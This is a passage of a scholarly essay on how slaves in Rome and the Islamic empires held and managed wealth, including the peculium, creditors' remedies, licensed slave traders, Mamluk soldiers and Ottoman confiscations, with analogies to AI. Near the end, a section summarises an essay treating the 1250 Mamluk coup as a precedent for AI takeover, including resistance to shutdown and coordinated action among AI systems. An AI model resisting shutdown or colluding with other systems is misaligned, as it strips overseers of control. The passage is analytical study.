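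Servius allowed the seller to recover very little. The seller could claim against the peculium only if something remained in it after deducting the slave's debts to his master. The new oxen counted as a benefit to the owner, but Servius deducted the price of the old ones, so the seller could recover only the difference. If the old team had sold for 2,000 sesterces and the new one cost 3,000, he would get 1,000. As Aubert points out, the seller would also have to find out what the old team had sold for.

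Neither Servius nor Alfenus mentions an action for the full price. Their silence fits the hypothesis that *quod iussu*, the *actio institoria*, or both did not yet exist. Aubert rejects this hypothesis because neither action would have applied anyway. *Quod iussu* would not have applied because the owner had given his order to the slave, not to the seller. The *actio institoria* would not have applied because a slave who leased a farm was a tenant, not an appointed manager.

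The Digest contains better evidence for his position. In a passage that Scott translates, Ulpian cites Servius, who died in 43 BC, for the view that a principal is liable for the whole amount when he puts someone in charge of a building or of buying grain. The author of the opinion about the oxen therefore knew of full liability for managers, so his not mentioning it in that case proves nothing.

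It is still unclear which action was the oldest. Aubert dates *de peculio* to the second half of the second century BC, after Cato wrote his farming manual in about 160 BC and before Varro wrote his. He argues partly from the animals, such as chickens and cows, that country slaves had long kept to add to their rations. He doubts that landowners would have accepted liability for every small bargain these slaves made, and concludes that the holdings were not peculium in the lawyers' sense, whatever people called them. Gamauf more cautiously dates the whole group of actions to between the third and first centuries BC, presumably in response to a steep increase in business by slaves. The order of the chapters in the praetor's edict does not help much. Ulpian says that the praetor dealt first with contracts that made the master fully liable and then with the peculium, but he presents this as the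 proper way to explain the subject, not as its history.

Whatever order the remedies appeared in, later ones did not replace earlier ones. Heine and Quintavalla (2023) study the Roman rules for what they might suggest about AI. In *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, they describe a gradual allocation of risk between owners and the people who dealt with their slaves.

### How close it came to a company

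A modern company can trade, borrow and fail without ruining its shareholders, and a slave with a peculium could do much the same for his master. *Depersonalization of Business in Ancient Rome* (Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti, 2011) argues that slave-run businesses had all the distinctive features of modern corporations and worked as their equivalent, because the slave at the centre of each business was not a legal person. It argues that Roman law developed this way because creating a company in law would have met cultural and institutional obstacles, while giving a slave a fund did not. The end of slavery and the fall of the Empire then stopped this development, and company law had to start again much later.

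The comparison is weaker for creditors than for the owner, and Hansmann and colleagues dispute it on that ground. They distinguish two protections that modern company law combines. Limited liability protects the owner's private wealth from the debts of the business. What they call entity shielding protects the assets of the business from the owner's private debts, so that its suppliers and lenders have the first claim on those assets. They treat entity shielding as the defining feature of a legal entity. The peculium had limited liability, but in their view it probably lacked entity shielding.

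Suppose that a slave's shop holds stock worth 100,000 sesterces and owes its suppliers 100,000. The master has no other property and owes a moneylender 300,000. If the shop were a company, the suppliers would be paid in full and the moneylender would get nothing. If all the creditors rank equally, as Hansmann and colleagues think they did, each recovers a quarter of what it is owed, so the suppliers get 25,000. The suppliers had to share the shop's assets with the master's private creditors but had no claim on his other wealth, even if he was solvent and the shop was empty. This is why Hansmann and colleagues describe the peculium as "a sort of anti-entity".

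Hansmann and colleagues admit that the sources are unclear, and their main argument is indirect. Augustus granted soldiers a special fund for their military earnings, and creditors of that fund had a claim ahead of the father's creditors. If jurists needed to say so for soldiers, they reason, the ordinary rule was presumably the opposite. The Italian scholars Di Porto and Solazzi believed that creditors of an ordinary peculium also had priority, apparently because it seemed logical to them. The inference from the soldiers' fund is stronger than that, but not conclusive. The fund was unusual in several ways, since the son could dispose of it while in service and leave it by will. A jurist might also have spelled out its rules simply because it was new.

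Hansmann and colleagues also suggest why the Romans might have wanted a master's private creditors to be able to reach the slave's fund. Without that rule, a master close to bankruptcy, who had no co-owners to object, could have moved his property into the fund, out of his creditors' reach, and let the slave gamble with it.

In practice, the shop's suppliers had more protection than the rule alone suggests. Because each fund had its own limit, creditors of one slave's business could not seize the stock of another's. If one slave ran two businesses, Ulpian wanted a separate distribution for each. The danger therefore came mainly from the master's own debts. Hansmann and colleagues think rich Romans who borrowed heavily usually did so to run for office, and a lender would almost certainly have noticed the campaign. They call the peculium a weak entity in practice, though not in law. This is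 close to what Abatino and his co-authors claim, except on whether "all the distinctive features" were present.

The peculium differed from a company in at least two ways. A company's capital stays in the company, whereas a master could withdraw the peculium whenever he liked, as long as he was not cheating creditors. A company also outlives its managers, whereas once a slave died or was sold, creditors had only a year to bring the action *de peculio* against the master who had owned him. After a sale, they could also sue the buyer.

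Still, the alternatives were poor. According to Hansmann and colleagues, one partner in an ordinary Roman partnership (*societas*) could not bind the others, so a supplier who wanted all of them liable had to get each one's agreement. A merchant could bind himself more easily through a slave he had put in charge of his shop than through a free partner.

Investors who wanted to pool their money might therefore have bought a slave together and given him a joint fund. Di Porto argued that Romans did this, which would make the peculium much more like a company with shareholders. Andreas Fleckner doubts that they did. In his abstract in Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on the Peculium* (2013), he objects that no surviving source shows anyone using a peculium to organise a larger venture, and that its rules were poorly suited to one.

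The Digest supports the objection about the rules. Gaius says that a creditor of a slave with several owners could sue any of them for the whole debt, up to the combined value of all their shares in the fund. If three owners had put in 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 sesterces, a creditor owed 100,000 could demand all of it from the smallest investor, who would then have to recover 80,000 from the other two. Gaius thought this did the investor no harm, because he could sue his partners. But if they had no money, he could lose far more than the 20,000 he had put in, whereas a modern shareholder can lose only the amount invested.

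Jurists discussed co-owned slaves at length. In one passage that Scott translates, the owners of a shop appoint a slave whom they own in unequal shares to manage it, so jurists did consider joint businesses with slave managers. But the same chapters also include many cases of heirs who inherited shares in the same slave, so co-ownership alone doesn't show that the owners planned to invest together.

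Fleckner wonders whether the peculium was mainly a way for fathers and masters to make gifts to people who could not legally own anything. This is plausible as an account of how the fund began. Gamauf also thinks that slaves had funds for their own use long before any praetor allowed lawsuits over them, and that a peculium became a legal matter only when its holder began dealing with outsiders. Fleckner's suggestion is less convincing as an account of what the fund became, because a gift that stays inside the household does not require rules about which of the slave's creditors gets paid first.

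## Rome: how much wealth slaves controlled, and what limited it

The jurists argued about who had to pay a slave's creditors, but they rarely gave the size of a real debt. Our best evidence for real sums is a set of wax tablets that excavators found in 1959 at a villa outside Pompeii. The tablets belonged to the Sulpicii, a group of freedmen who lent money at Puteoli, the port near Naples where grain ships from Egypt docked. According to Trismegistos, a database of ancient texts, the Sulpicii lent up to 1,280,000 sesterces over twenty years. Some of the tablets concern loans that a slave named Hesychus made to a dealer.

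### Hesychus and the grain dealer

On 28 June AD 37, Gaius Novius Eunus borrowed 10,000 sesterces, when a legionary earned 900 a year. As security he pledged about 7,000 modii of Egyptian wheat (a modius was nearly nine litres) and about 4,000 modii of chickpeas, lentils and other foods, all stored in a public warehouse. On 2 July he borrowed another 3,000. Judaism and Rome's *An oath sworn to Jupiter (TPSulp 68)* (2022), an online commentary on one of the tablets, explains the loans as speculation, with Eunus buying stock to hold because wheat was cheap when the ships came in and more expensive later in the year.

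His plan went badly, and on 15 September 39 he still owed 1,250 sesterces. He swore by Jupiter, the deified Augustus and the guardian spirit of the emperor Caligula to pay on 1 November. If he was late, he would be guilty of perjury and owe a further 20 sesterces a day, enough to double the debt in about two months.

The tablets show that Hesychus was a slave at the time of the first loan, although Judaism and Rome calls him an imperial freedman. *The Latinity of C. Novius Eunus* (Adams 1990) prints both copies of the first contract, Eunus's own misspelt version and a scribe's correct one. In both, Eunus acknowledges a loan from Euenus, a freedman of the emperor Tiberius. Euenus was absent and acted "through Hesychus his slave". By September 39, Eunus was describing Hesychus as a slave of Caligula with the additional name Euenianus. *Vicarius and Vicarianus in the Familia Caesaris* (Weaver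 1964), a study of the emperor's slaves and freedmen, traces such names to a previous owner. Hesychus had therefore passed from Euenus to the emperor without being freed.

The loans are better evidence of a slave's control than of his wealth. In 37, Eunus promised to repay Euenus, and Euenus's slave Hesychus accepted the promise on his behalf. Two years later, Eunus described the balance as money he had borrowed from Hesychus, and agreed to pay either Hesychus or one of the Sulpicii. The debt may by then have belonged to Hesychus's peculium, or he may still have been managing the account, now for a new owner. In either case, Hesychus had dealt with a free merchant in his owner's absence and pursued the debt for two years. Another slave, Diognetus, rented storage space to the creditor on behalf of his own master.

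### The emperor's treasurers

*Dispensatores*, slaves who received and paid out money for the emperor or a rich household, handled much larger sums. One of them, Musicus Scurranus, served under Tiberius at the treasury for the province around Lyon. When he died on a visit to Rome, the slaves with him put up an inscription in his honour. It lists sixteen of them, including a business agent, three secretaries, a doctor, two cooks and two keepers of the silver plate. All sixteen were his *vicarii*, slaves held in another slave's peculium, and he probably had more at home.

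Few inscriptions record a treasurer with a household like Scurranus's. Weaver lists about 25 texts that record an imperial treasurer with one vicarius, and only four, including Scurranus's, that record more. The count probably understates what treasurers held, because people put up inscriptions to commemorate someone rather than to list his property. Not every vicarius was a business assistant, since one at Carthage was four years old.

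Pliny the Elder gives more striking examples in his *Natural History*, an encyclopaedia of the AD 70s. Rotundus, a slave who served as the emperor Claudius's treasurer in Nearer Spain, owned a silver dish weighing 500 pounds and had a workshop built to make it. He also had eight matching dishes of 250 pounds each. The nine dishes together would have weighed over 800 kilograms, enough silver to mint about 840,000 sesterces. Pliny also reports that Nero took 13 million sesterces to free the treasurer who had handled the money for a war in Armenia.

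Pliny was complaining about extravagance, so he had reason to choose outrageous cases and not to question them closely. He remarks that the 13 million was the price of the war, not of the man, which implies that the treasurer had enriched himself from the funds in his care. The money a treasurer handled was distinct from the money he could call his own. Richard Gamauf, in Schermaier's volume, discusses a will in which an owner freed his treasurer, Calenus, and let him keep everything that was "his" plus a hundred coins. Gamauf is sure that Calenus had controlled far more of the estate than that.

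### Pallas and Narcissus

Pallas and Narcissus, the two most powerful former slaves in Claudius's government, held their power as free men. Pallas ran the emperor's accounts and Narcissus his correspondence. In AD 48, Claudius's wife Messalina held a wedding with another man. According to the historian Tacitus, Narcissus took command of the imperial guard for a day and ordered her execution. Pallas then backed Agrippina, who became the emperor's next wife. Tacitus puts Pallas's fortune at 300 million sesterces, and Cassius Dio, a later historian, puts Narcissus's at 400 million.

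As freedmen, both could own property, make contracts and sue, so their fortunes show what a slave's training and connections could lead to, as Phormion's career did in Athens, rather than how much a slave could hold. Pierangelo Buongiorno, also in Schermaier, finds that the law gave the emperor's slaves and freedmen no privileges beyond those of other slaves and freedmen. Pallas received high honours but in law still ranked below people born free.

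The imperial freedmen's power depended on the emperor's favour. Soon after Claudius died in 54, Agrippina drove Narcissus to his death. Nero dismissed Pallas the next year and, according to Tacitus, had him poisoned in 62 for his money. Emperors later gave the leading posts to equestrians, the wealthy citizens who ranked below senators, though freedmen went on managing imperial property.

Edward Cohen's *Roman Inequality* (2023) relies on Tacitus for its account of these men, but Tacitus was hostile to them. A reviewer for the Bryn Mawr Classical Review objects that, even a generation later, writers found it much easier to blame an emperor's servants than the emperor. This casts doubt on the stories of intrigue more than on the two men's immense wealth, which Pliny also reports.

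### How many slaves lived like this

Cohen argues that Roman law gave some enslaved people economic opportunities that most of the free poor never had. In his view, the jurists knew it was contradictory for property to hold property, but tolerated this because commerce depended on it. He also argues that slaves usually kept their peculium when freed. He suggests that some poor but skilled free people even sold themselves into slavery under contracts that promised them a fund and eventual freedom.

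The reviewer of *Roman Inequality* finds its legal argument persuasive but says the book leaves the scale unclear. Cohen himself admits that nobody can count the people who sold themselves into slavery. Inscriptions don't solve the problem, because only people with money could pay for them.

But according to Schermaier, most Roman slaves worked on large estates, in quarries and mines or on galleys, and their lives were miserable and usually short. They left little evidence, but historians know a great deal about the much smaller number of favoured household slaves.

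Historians disagree about how many slaves had a peculium. Gamauf reports that Kyle Harper thinks only a privileged few did, whereas Andreas Wacke infers from the elaborate law on it that substantial funds were fairly common. Wacke's inference is risky, since a few large bankruptcies could have given the jurists plenty to argue about. The word "peculium" appears more than a thousand times in legal texts and hardly ever elsewhere. Gamauf argues that slaves seldom used the lawyers' word and simply called their property "mine", so its rarity outside legal texts doesn't prove Harper right.

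On a farm, the fund was probably a few animals. Varro, in his farming manual, advised owners to let slaves have such a fund because it made them keener to work. Gamauf uses scattered Roman evidence and parallels from the American South to reconstruct how the fund might grow. An owner notices that one slave looks better fed than his rations allow, and learns that he earns money in his spare time by running errands and doing repairs. The owner lightens his duties, watches how he uses the extra time, and eventually invests some of his own money in the slave's business. Later he may let the slave dispose of the fund freely and agree on a price for his freedom.

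The most vivid picture of rich freedmen comes from Petronius's comic novel, the *Satyrica*, in which the freedman Trimalchio has too many slaves to know them all. But the novel exaggerates. In his chapter on treasurers, Gamauf points out that the births announced on one of Trimalchio's estates would require a population of 1.5 million slaves. He therefore compares the novel with passing remarks by jurists, who had no reason to exaggerate a treasurer's wealth or make him funny. Ulpian, for example, thought that an insult to a slave mattered more if the slave was a treasurer than if he was an ordinary slave.

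The evidence suggests that a few slaves controlled great wealth, a larger group of unknown size ran shops and farms, and most had little or nothing.

### Why the firms stayed small

Even slaves who ran businesses mostly ran small or medium-sized ones. Drawing on the Digest, Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020) argue in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* that every additional owner, under-slave or lender had to guard against people who knew more than he did, and that the costs of doing so eventually outweighed the gains from growth.

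They illustrate the trouble among owners with some arithmetic. Suppose an owner spends *m* to watch one partner. If every owner watches every other, *n* owners spend *n*(*n* − 1)*m* in total, which is 2*m* for two owners, 6*m* for three, 12*m* for four and 90*m* for ten. If each new owner's capital brought in extra profit of 10*m*, a fifth owner would be worth having because he would add only 8*m* to the cost of watching, but a seventh would not because he would add 12*m*. Owners could save money by leaving the watching to one partner, but then they would have to trust him.

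Co-owners of a slave had good reason to watch each other. A creditor could sue any one of them for the whole debt, so each bore the risk that the others would go bankrupt. Gaius gave this rule of full liability for a shared peculium, and in Digest 14.3.13 the jurist Julian applied it to the co-owners of a slave manager, however unequal their stakes.

Digest 14.4.3 concerns a slave with two owners, only one of whom knows that the slave is trading with his fund. Ulpian, following Julian, doesn't let one owner's knowledge increase the other's liability. Only the owner who knows loses his priority over the other creditors. The ruling didn't address a problem that Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci point out, which is that an owner who knew more about the business could use that knowledge for himself, for instance when deciding whether to stay in it.

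A second difficulty was that a slave might not do what his owner wanted. In Digest 15.1.37, a slave has permission to buy an under-slave for eight gold coins and buys a more expensive one. Julian charges the extra to the slave's fund and not to the owner's other property. In Digest 15.3.3, a slave borrows money supposedly for his owner's affairs and spends it on something else. Either the owner, who gained nothing, or the lender, who believed the slave, has to bear that loss.

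A slave could hold under-slaves (vicarii), who could hold vicarii of their own, and Gamauf describes how a hierarchy might develop without the owner planning it. The owner might not know what the slaves at the bottom were doing. In Digest 14.4.5, the slave above an under-slave knows that he is trading but the owner does not, so Ulpian holds the owner liable only up to the value of the under-slave's fund.

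The owner could also lose money by lending to an under-slave. In Digest 15.1.38, Stichus has an under-slave, Pamphilus, who is worth ten and owes the owner five. When a creditor of Stichus sues the owner, Africanus counts Pamphilus at the full ten, because nobody can be part of his own peculium. The owner therefore cannot deduct the five he is owed, which leaves more for the creditor.

Borrowing was also difficult, because an outside lender usually ranked behind the owner and could not tell how much the owner would deduct. Paulus also let the owner deduct debts that outsiders owed him if the slave had promised to take them over. Nor could a lender stop the slave from borrowing more elsewhere. When the trading stock was shared out, a creditor who was paid in full had to promise to refund part of the money if other creditors appeared later. This reduced the incentive to rush to court, but the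 creditor could not be sure of keeping the full payment.

Lenders could protect themselves by charging high interest or taking security. A lender who held a pledge ranked even ahead of the owner. But both limited growth, because a business can afford only so much interest and can pledge only what it already has, as Eunus did with his wheat.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci do not estimate the best size for a firm, and a case in the Digest doesn't show how often the problem arose. Free partners also had to watch each other, so the argument may better explain why Roman businesses in general were small than why slave-run ones were. The imperial treasurers do fit the explanation, though. The emperor had no co-owners and didn't need to borrow against a slave's fund, so his main remaining problem was controlling the slaves themselves.

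### Accounts, punishment and the price of freedom

An owner's first means of control was the accounts, which were poor. Roman bookkeepers listed debts and credits by date. They did not use double entry, which records each transaction twice so that errors show up, and no independent auditor certified the accounts. Those who supplied the figures also had reasons to distort them. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci cite the legal historian Alfons Bürge, who notes that an owner facing creditors gained by making the fund look small and the slave's debts to him look large. The slave gained by exaggerating what his owner owed him.

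Accounts helped even less when the slave was overseas. In Digest 40.9.10, Gaius remarks that men who trade abroad through slaves and freedmen often think they are richer than they are. They may have been losing money for years without knowing it, and they generously free slaves when they can no longer pay their creditors.

Owners therefore relied on slaves to watch each other. According to Gamauf, sending more than one slave on a journey helped, because a man tempted to steal had to fear that his companion would betray him. Any loss that a vicarius caused came out of the fund of the slave who held him, which gave that slave a reason to be careful. But these checks worked only on a slave who cared about losing his fund or feared what his owner would do to him.

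Slaves had good reason to fear their owners, who could have them beaten. A fund gave a slave some protection, because if he broke something valuable he could offer to pay for it instead of being flogged. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci suggest that disputes between slave managers left little trace in the law partly because owners could so readily use force. The reviewer of *Roman Inequality* criticises Cohen for saying almost nothing about violence. The omission is serious for this question, because a slave who lost his owner's money could be tortured, while a free employee risked losing his job and being sued.

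The state backed the owner's violence. If a slave murdered his owner, a decree of the Senate required the execution of every slave who had been under the same roof. In AD 61, a slave killed Pedanius Secundus, the official in charge of public order in Rome, who had 400 slaves in his household. Crowds protested against killing so many innocent people. The jurist Cassius Longinus persuaded the Senate to carry out the executions, arguing that a master who lived alone among many slaves was safe only if they were afraid.

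Such a threat gave every slave in the house a reason to report a plot. It worked only because slaves could suffer physically and did not want to die. It also worked less well at a distance because, as Gamauf notes, a slave whose fund allowed him to live elsewhere might escape the executions.

Owners could also offer slaves their freedom. Strictly, a slave could not buy anything from his owner, because his money already belonged to the owner, but he could arrange for someone else to buy him with money from the fund and then free him. Ulpian objected that a slave could not have "his own cash", but was willing to overlook this. An owner might also require the slave to train a replacement before leaving.

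The chance to buy his freedom gave a slave a reason to come back from a long journey with his owner's money. If he ran away, he would live as a fugitive, often without his partner and children, whose freedom might be part of the same bargain. But the chance to buy his freedom also gave him a reason to hide his success, because his owner could charge more if he seemed more capable. Gamauf mentions slaves who tried to keep some information from their owners for this reason.

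An owner could also break a promise to free a slave, which could be dangerous. Tacitus gives two possible motives for the murder of Pedanius by his slave. Either Pedanius had agreed a price for the slave's freedom and then refused to free him, or the two were sexual rivals. In the Senate debate, Cassius ridiculed the idea that such a slave could have any grievance about money. Roman law later enforced some bargains for freedom, which Gamauf takes as evidence that the public had an interest in slaves continuing to believe in them.

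Not all slaves could hope for freedom. Weaver thinks most could reasonably expect early manumission, but Gamauf thinks most were probably too old, too lowly or too far from their owners to expect it. Weaver's evidence comes largely from inscriptions, which over-represent the successful, so Gamauf is more likely to be right about slaves on remote estates. Some owners offered slaves with little prospect of freedom a smaller reward. Pliny the Younger let his slaves make informal wills and leave their belongings to others in the household.

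Without such permission, a slave could not pass on anything he had built up. Scurranus's secretaries, cooks and silver belonged to the emperor throughout his career and remained the emperor's when he died. A slave had only his own lifetime in which to make money and enjoy it as a free man, so an owner could get a great deal of work out of him by promising to free him in ten years.

Owners also had to consider that a peculium might be worth little without the slave who ran it. Gamauf compares it to a sole trader's business. The jurists' usual example of a slave valued for his personal skill was a painter. An owner who killed him in a rage would lose that skill and keep only the brushes.

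## The Islamic empires: authorised slave traders, slave soldiers and slave ministers

A Roman creditor could claim against a slave's fund, or peculium, but not against the slave himself, because a slave could not be part of his own peculium. Muslim jurists faced the same commercial problem some centuries later, and many let creditors have the slave sold.

The most detailed rules come from the Hanafi school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law and later the official school of the Ottoman Empire. Al-Qudūrī, a Hanafi jurist who died in Baghdad in 1037, summarised them in a short manual, translated into English as *Mukhtaṣar al-Qudūrī* (Ta-Ha Publishers, 2010). One chapter covers the *maʾdhūn*, a slave whose master has licensed him to trade. *İslâm Hukukunda Ticari Bir Figür Olarak Tacir Köle (el-Abdu’l-Me’zûn)* (Akyüz and Hacak, 2025) compares the Hanafi rules with those of the other schools.

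### A licence to trade

Hanafi jurists reasoned that a slave, as a human being with reason and speech, was already capable of making contracts. Only his master's rights over him prevented him from doing so, and the master lifted this restriction by licensing him to trade. The master could not lift it for one trade alone, so a slave licensed to sell cloth could also sell grain. A Roman shipowner, by contrast, could limit his captain to one kind of cargo.

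A master who demanded a regular payment from his slave, as some Babylonian and Athenian owners did, implicitly licensed him to trade, because the slave could raise the money no other way. Sending a slave out once for bread or a coat did not license him, because the master was only using him as a servant.

A licensed slave could buy and sell, give and take pledges, hire free workers, and go to court over his dealings. His admission of a debt was binding. He could even trade with his own master, as long as the price did not favour the master. He could not marry on his own authority, free a slave, or make gifts other than a little food or a meal for someone who had fed him.

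To withdraw the licence, the master had to tell people in the market. If he told only the slave, the licence continued, and suppliers who had heard nothing could still safely give the slave credit. The licence ended automatically if the master died, went mad, or abandoned Islam and moved to enemy territory, or if the slave ran away.

The Shafi'i school, another of the four, regarded the licensed slave as close to being his master's agent, like Dina at the counter of Anna's bakery. On this view, the slave could not trade with his master, and the master could withdraw the licence without announcing it.

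### The slave as security

The schools disagreed most about unpaid debts. In an example from Akyüz and Hacak, a master gives his slave 20,000 dirhams to trade with. The slave himself would sell for 4,000. He buys dates worth 40,000 from two merchants, half in cash and half on credit, so he owes each merchant 10,000. Thieves take some of the dates on the road and the rest are ruined.

Under Hanafi law, the merchants could go to court and have the slave sold, unless his master paid to keep him. Each merchant would receive 2,000 dirhams from the sale. They could not claim the remaining 16,000 from the master, who had lost his capital and his slave, worth 24,000 in all. The slave still owed the 16,000, but the merchants could demand it only if he became free, which Akyüz and Hacak think was unlikely for a slave in debt.

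Under Shafi'i law, creditors could claim the trading stock and the slave's earnings but could not have him sold. Here nothing was left, so the merchants would have to wait until he was freed to be paid. Shafi'i jurists defended this by arguing that anyone who dealt with a slave knowingly accepted the risk. Hanafi jurists thought it unfair to creditors, since earnings might run out and the slave might never be freed. Akyüz and Hacak add, plausibly, that merchants would have been less willing to deal with the slave if they had no claim on him. Their argument that the master would also have traded at no risk to himself goes too far, because in their own example he loses his 20,000 dirhams under either rule.

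The idea of selling an insolvent slave is older than al-Qudūrī. *Musannaf Ibn Abi Shaybah*, a ninth-century collection of earlier opinions, credits a jurist called Ibrahim with the view that the master of an insolvent licensed slave could sell him and divide the price among the creditors, and owed them nothing more. It also cites al-Zuhri's view that a master owed nothing if his slave had traded without permission, and that the slave had to pay once he was free.

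Roman law let a master deduct what his slave owed him before outside creditors received anything, whereas Hanafi law put the master last. If a master sold goods to his slave on credit and handed them over, he lost his right to the price. He could protect himself only by keeping the goods until the slave paid. He also could not escape the creditors' claims by freeing the slave. In the example, he would owe them the slave's value, 4,000 dirhams, and they could immediately pursue the freedman for the rest.

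Abu Hanifa, the school's founder, went further. If a slave's debts exceeded both his property and his own value, the master no longer owned what the slave held, and so could not free any slaves the slave had. Abu Hanifa's two leading pupils, Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani, held that the master was still the owner. On Abu Hanifa's view, the master's private creditors presumably could not take the goods, since the goods were not his. At least once the business was insolvent, the slave's suppliers would then have had a protection that, according to Hansmann and colleagues, the Roman peculium probably lacked.

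The rule on insolvent slaves survived into Ottoman times. Çatalcalı Ali Efendi, a seventeenth-century chief mufti, held that a master could not interfere with his licensed slave's earnings when the slave's debts exceeded them.

These rules protected lenders partly at the slave's expense. A slave who lost a cargo to thieves might end up with a new owner and a debt four times his own price, payable if he ever became free. But Hanafi law also gave slaves a way to enforce a bargain for their freedom. If a master told his slave that he would be free once he paid a thousand dirhams, the slave became licensed to trade. When he brought the money, a judge would compel the master to take it and free him.

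### What licensed slaves handled

The surviving figures for licensed slaves' capital are large but not very reliable. According to al-Sarakhsi, an eleventh-century Hanafi jurist, al-Abbas, an uncle of the Prophet Muhammad, had twenty slaves who each traded with 10,000 dirhams. A sheep cost between five and ten dirhams, so each slave could have bought 1,000 to 2,000 sheep. Dividing the 200,000 dirhams among them also limited what al-Abbas could lose through any one slave. Ibn Kathir, a fourteenth-century historian, writes that al-Zubayr, one of the Prophet's companions, had a thousand slaves who paid him a regular levy. Both numbers are suspiciously round, and both men lived in the seventh century, long before these writers. The capital in al-Sarakhsi's account also came from al-Abbas, so the figure shows what his slaves controlled rather than what they had for themselves.

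Akyüz and Hacak infer from the length of the Hanafi chapters on licensed slaves that such traders were common. This is as risky as the similar inference about the Roman peculium. A better clue is that the jurist al-Tahawi (d. 933) included a model contract for licensing a slave in a book of legal forms, since people seldom draft standard forms for arrangements that nobody makes.

A slave's licence to trade ended when his master died. Slave soldiers could become more powerful when a ruler died, because his family might depend on them to keep the throne.

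### Soldiers bought as boys

From the ninth century, the Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad bought young foreigners from slave markets and trained them as soldiers, known in Arabic as *mamluk*, or "owned". Unlike tribal allies, who had their own chiefs and relatives to serve, these soldiers had only the ruler.

Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled Egypt in the 1240s, relied heavily on slave soldiers because he feared his relatives in the Ayyubid dynasty, Saladin's family. He bought about a thousand boys, mostly Turkic, and housed them on an island in the Nile, where they became known as the Bahriyya. The boys arrived as pagans, converted to Islam, and spent years learning Arabic, horsemanship and warfare. After their training, the sultan freed them and granted them income from land.

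Two rules were supposed to prevent the slave soldiers from founding powerful families. Their land grants returned to the state when they died, and their sons could not join the corps. The sons were born free and Muslim, and Islamic law forbade enslaving freeborn Muslims, so each generation of recruits had to come from abroad.

In 1249, Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army. Al-Salih died that November. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, a former slave, concealed his death with the help of a eunuch and the Mamluk commanders, and they ran the state in his name. The Bahriyya played a decisive part in defeating the crusaders, and Louis became a prisoner in the spring of 1250.

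Al-Salih's son Turanshah had meanwhile arrived to claim the throne. He began giving high offices to followers he had brought, and threatened to purge the senior Mamluks and take back the patronage they controlled. On 2 May 1250 the Mamluks killed him and left his body on the bank of the Nile.

The Mamluk officers took the throne in stages. They first made Shajar al-Durr ruler, with one of their own as commander-in-chief. When supporters of the old dynasty revolted, the officers named a young Ayyubid prince sultan but kept the real power.

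Forty-seven Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt and Syria over the 267 years before the Ottoman conquest of 1517, with an average reign of less than six years. By the late thirteenth century, Mamluks had full control over which boys to buy, how to train them and whom to promote. A new sultan usually replaced his predecessor's senior men with his own and bought fresh recruits. The bar on inheritance was weaker in practice, especially in the highest ranks. Qalawun, a former slave soldier, became sultan in 1279, and his descendants held the throne, with interruptions, until 1382.

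### The coup as a precedent for AI

A 2025 essay on AI alignment presents the coup of 1250 as a precedent for an AI takeover, because a ruling class trained capable servants to be loyal, gave them more and more of the work of the state, and lost power to them in a crisis. The essay likens Turanshah's threatened purge to an attempt to shut an AI system down, and the Mamluks' control of recruitment to AI systems that copy and adapt themselves. It concludes that loyalty at the end of training does not guarantee loyalty later. It also argues that the Mamluks could take power without superior intelligence because they were better at their jobs than anyone else and stayed united when it mattered.

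The essay is partly a joke, but its point about dependence is right. The dynasty had just relied on the Bahriyya regiment to defeat a crusade. When Turanshah turned against the regiment's leaders, his own followers could not protect him. Anna depends on Boris in the same way, though on a much smaller scale.

But al-Salih had already freed the men who killed his son, so the coup is not an example of people without rights gathering wealth. As free Muslims they could own property, and they commanded the best cavalry in the country. They took the state's revenue by force. An enslaved trader in Baghdad or Puteoli had none of these advantages, and he kept his wealth only as long as his master and the courts allowed.

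The coup also depended on how al-Salih had organised his soldiers. They had grown up together on one island, and Turanshah threatened all their leaders at once, so each had good reason to expect the others to act. The rules about land grants and sons limited what a Mamluk could leave behind when he died, but did not stop living soldiers from acting together. This suggests asking whether many AI systems could act together, as well as how much any one of them could accumulate.

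One coup does not show how often such arrangements fail. Turkic guards murdered the Abbasid caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861, but his family kept the caliphate. The Ottoman sultans built an infantry corps, the Janissaries, from boys taken from Christian families. Janissaries killed Sultan Osman II in 1622, but his dynasty reigned for another three hundred years.

### The sultan's servants

The Ottomans also recruited ministers in this way. The sultan's soldiers and officials were his *kul*, a word that can mean "servant" or "slave". Sokullu Mehmed, born to a Christian family in Bosnia, entered the sultan's service as a boy and converted to Islam. He married a daughter of Selim II and was grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, from 1565 until his death in 1579.

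High office could make a man very rich, but the sultan could take his wealth. From the fifteenth century, sultans confiscated officials' estates, a practice called *müsadere*. *Confiscation by the Ruler* (Arslantaş, 2017) defines it as the transfer of property from a select group of people to the treasury, either after death or as a punishment. It often accompanied a political execution. But according to *The Practice of Confistication About Ruling Class in Ottoman State*, the state also took the property of officials who died naturally. It wanted to prevent rivals to the central government from emerging and to stop officials from getting rich by abusing their posts.

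An estate from 1794 illustrates how the process worked, although its owner was not a minister. Hacı Hasan of Bursa was a tax farmer, who collected taxes under contract to the government. When he died, the government sent an official to confiscate his estate, and the official's inventory came to 723,846.5 kuruş, or about £90,000 at the exchange rate of 1800. Hasan's heirs negotiated to pay 300,000 kuruş, about 41 per cent of the total, in cash in three annual instalments, and kept the rest. Arslantaş notes that such settlements were not uncommon in the eighteenth century.

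The government had reason to settle, because a full confiscation was slow and expensive and the heirs could offer cash. Arslantaş finds that the outcome varied with the time and place, the kind of property, and the family's bargaining position. His later study of attempted confiscations, *Confiscation as Governance in the Ottoman Empire, 1750-1839* (Arslantaş 2026), concludes that the government used them selectively, which let it discipline its agents and redistribute offices without losing the allies it needed.

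He also reports that confiscations reached an unprecedented level in this period, when wars and financial crises made the government more dependent on powerful men in the provinces. The threat of confiscation had not stopped these men from growing rich, though confiscation let the sultan recover part of their wealth.

Ottoman officials were much less able to unite against the sultan than the Bahriyya had been against al-Salih's heir, because they competed with one another for offices and one man's fall could give his rivals an opening. Arslantaş argues that a main reason sultans could keep confiscating property was that their targets had difficulty acting together.

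### Endowments

An official who expected the treasury to take his estate had good reason to move property out of the estate while he was alive. The usual way was to found a *waqf*, an endowment that removes property from ordinary ownership and dedicates its income to a stated purpose or to named people. Sokullu Mehmed endowed mosques, schools and inns. An endowment could be both an act of piety and a way to provide for the founder's family.

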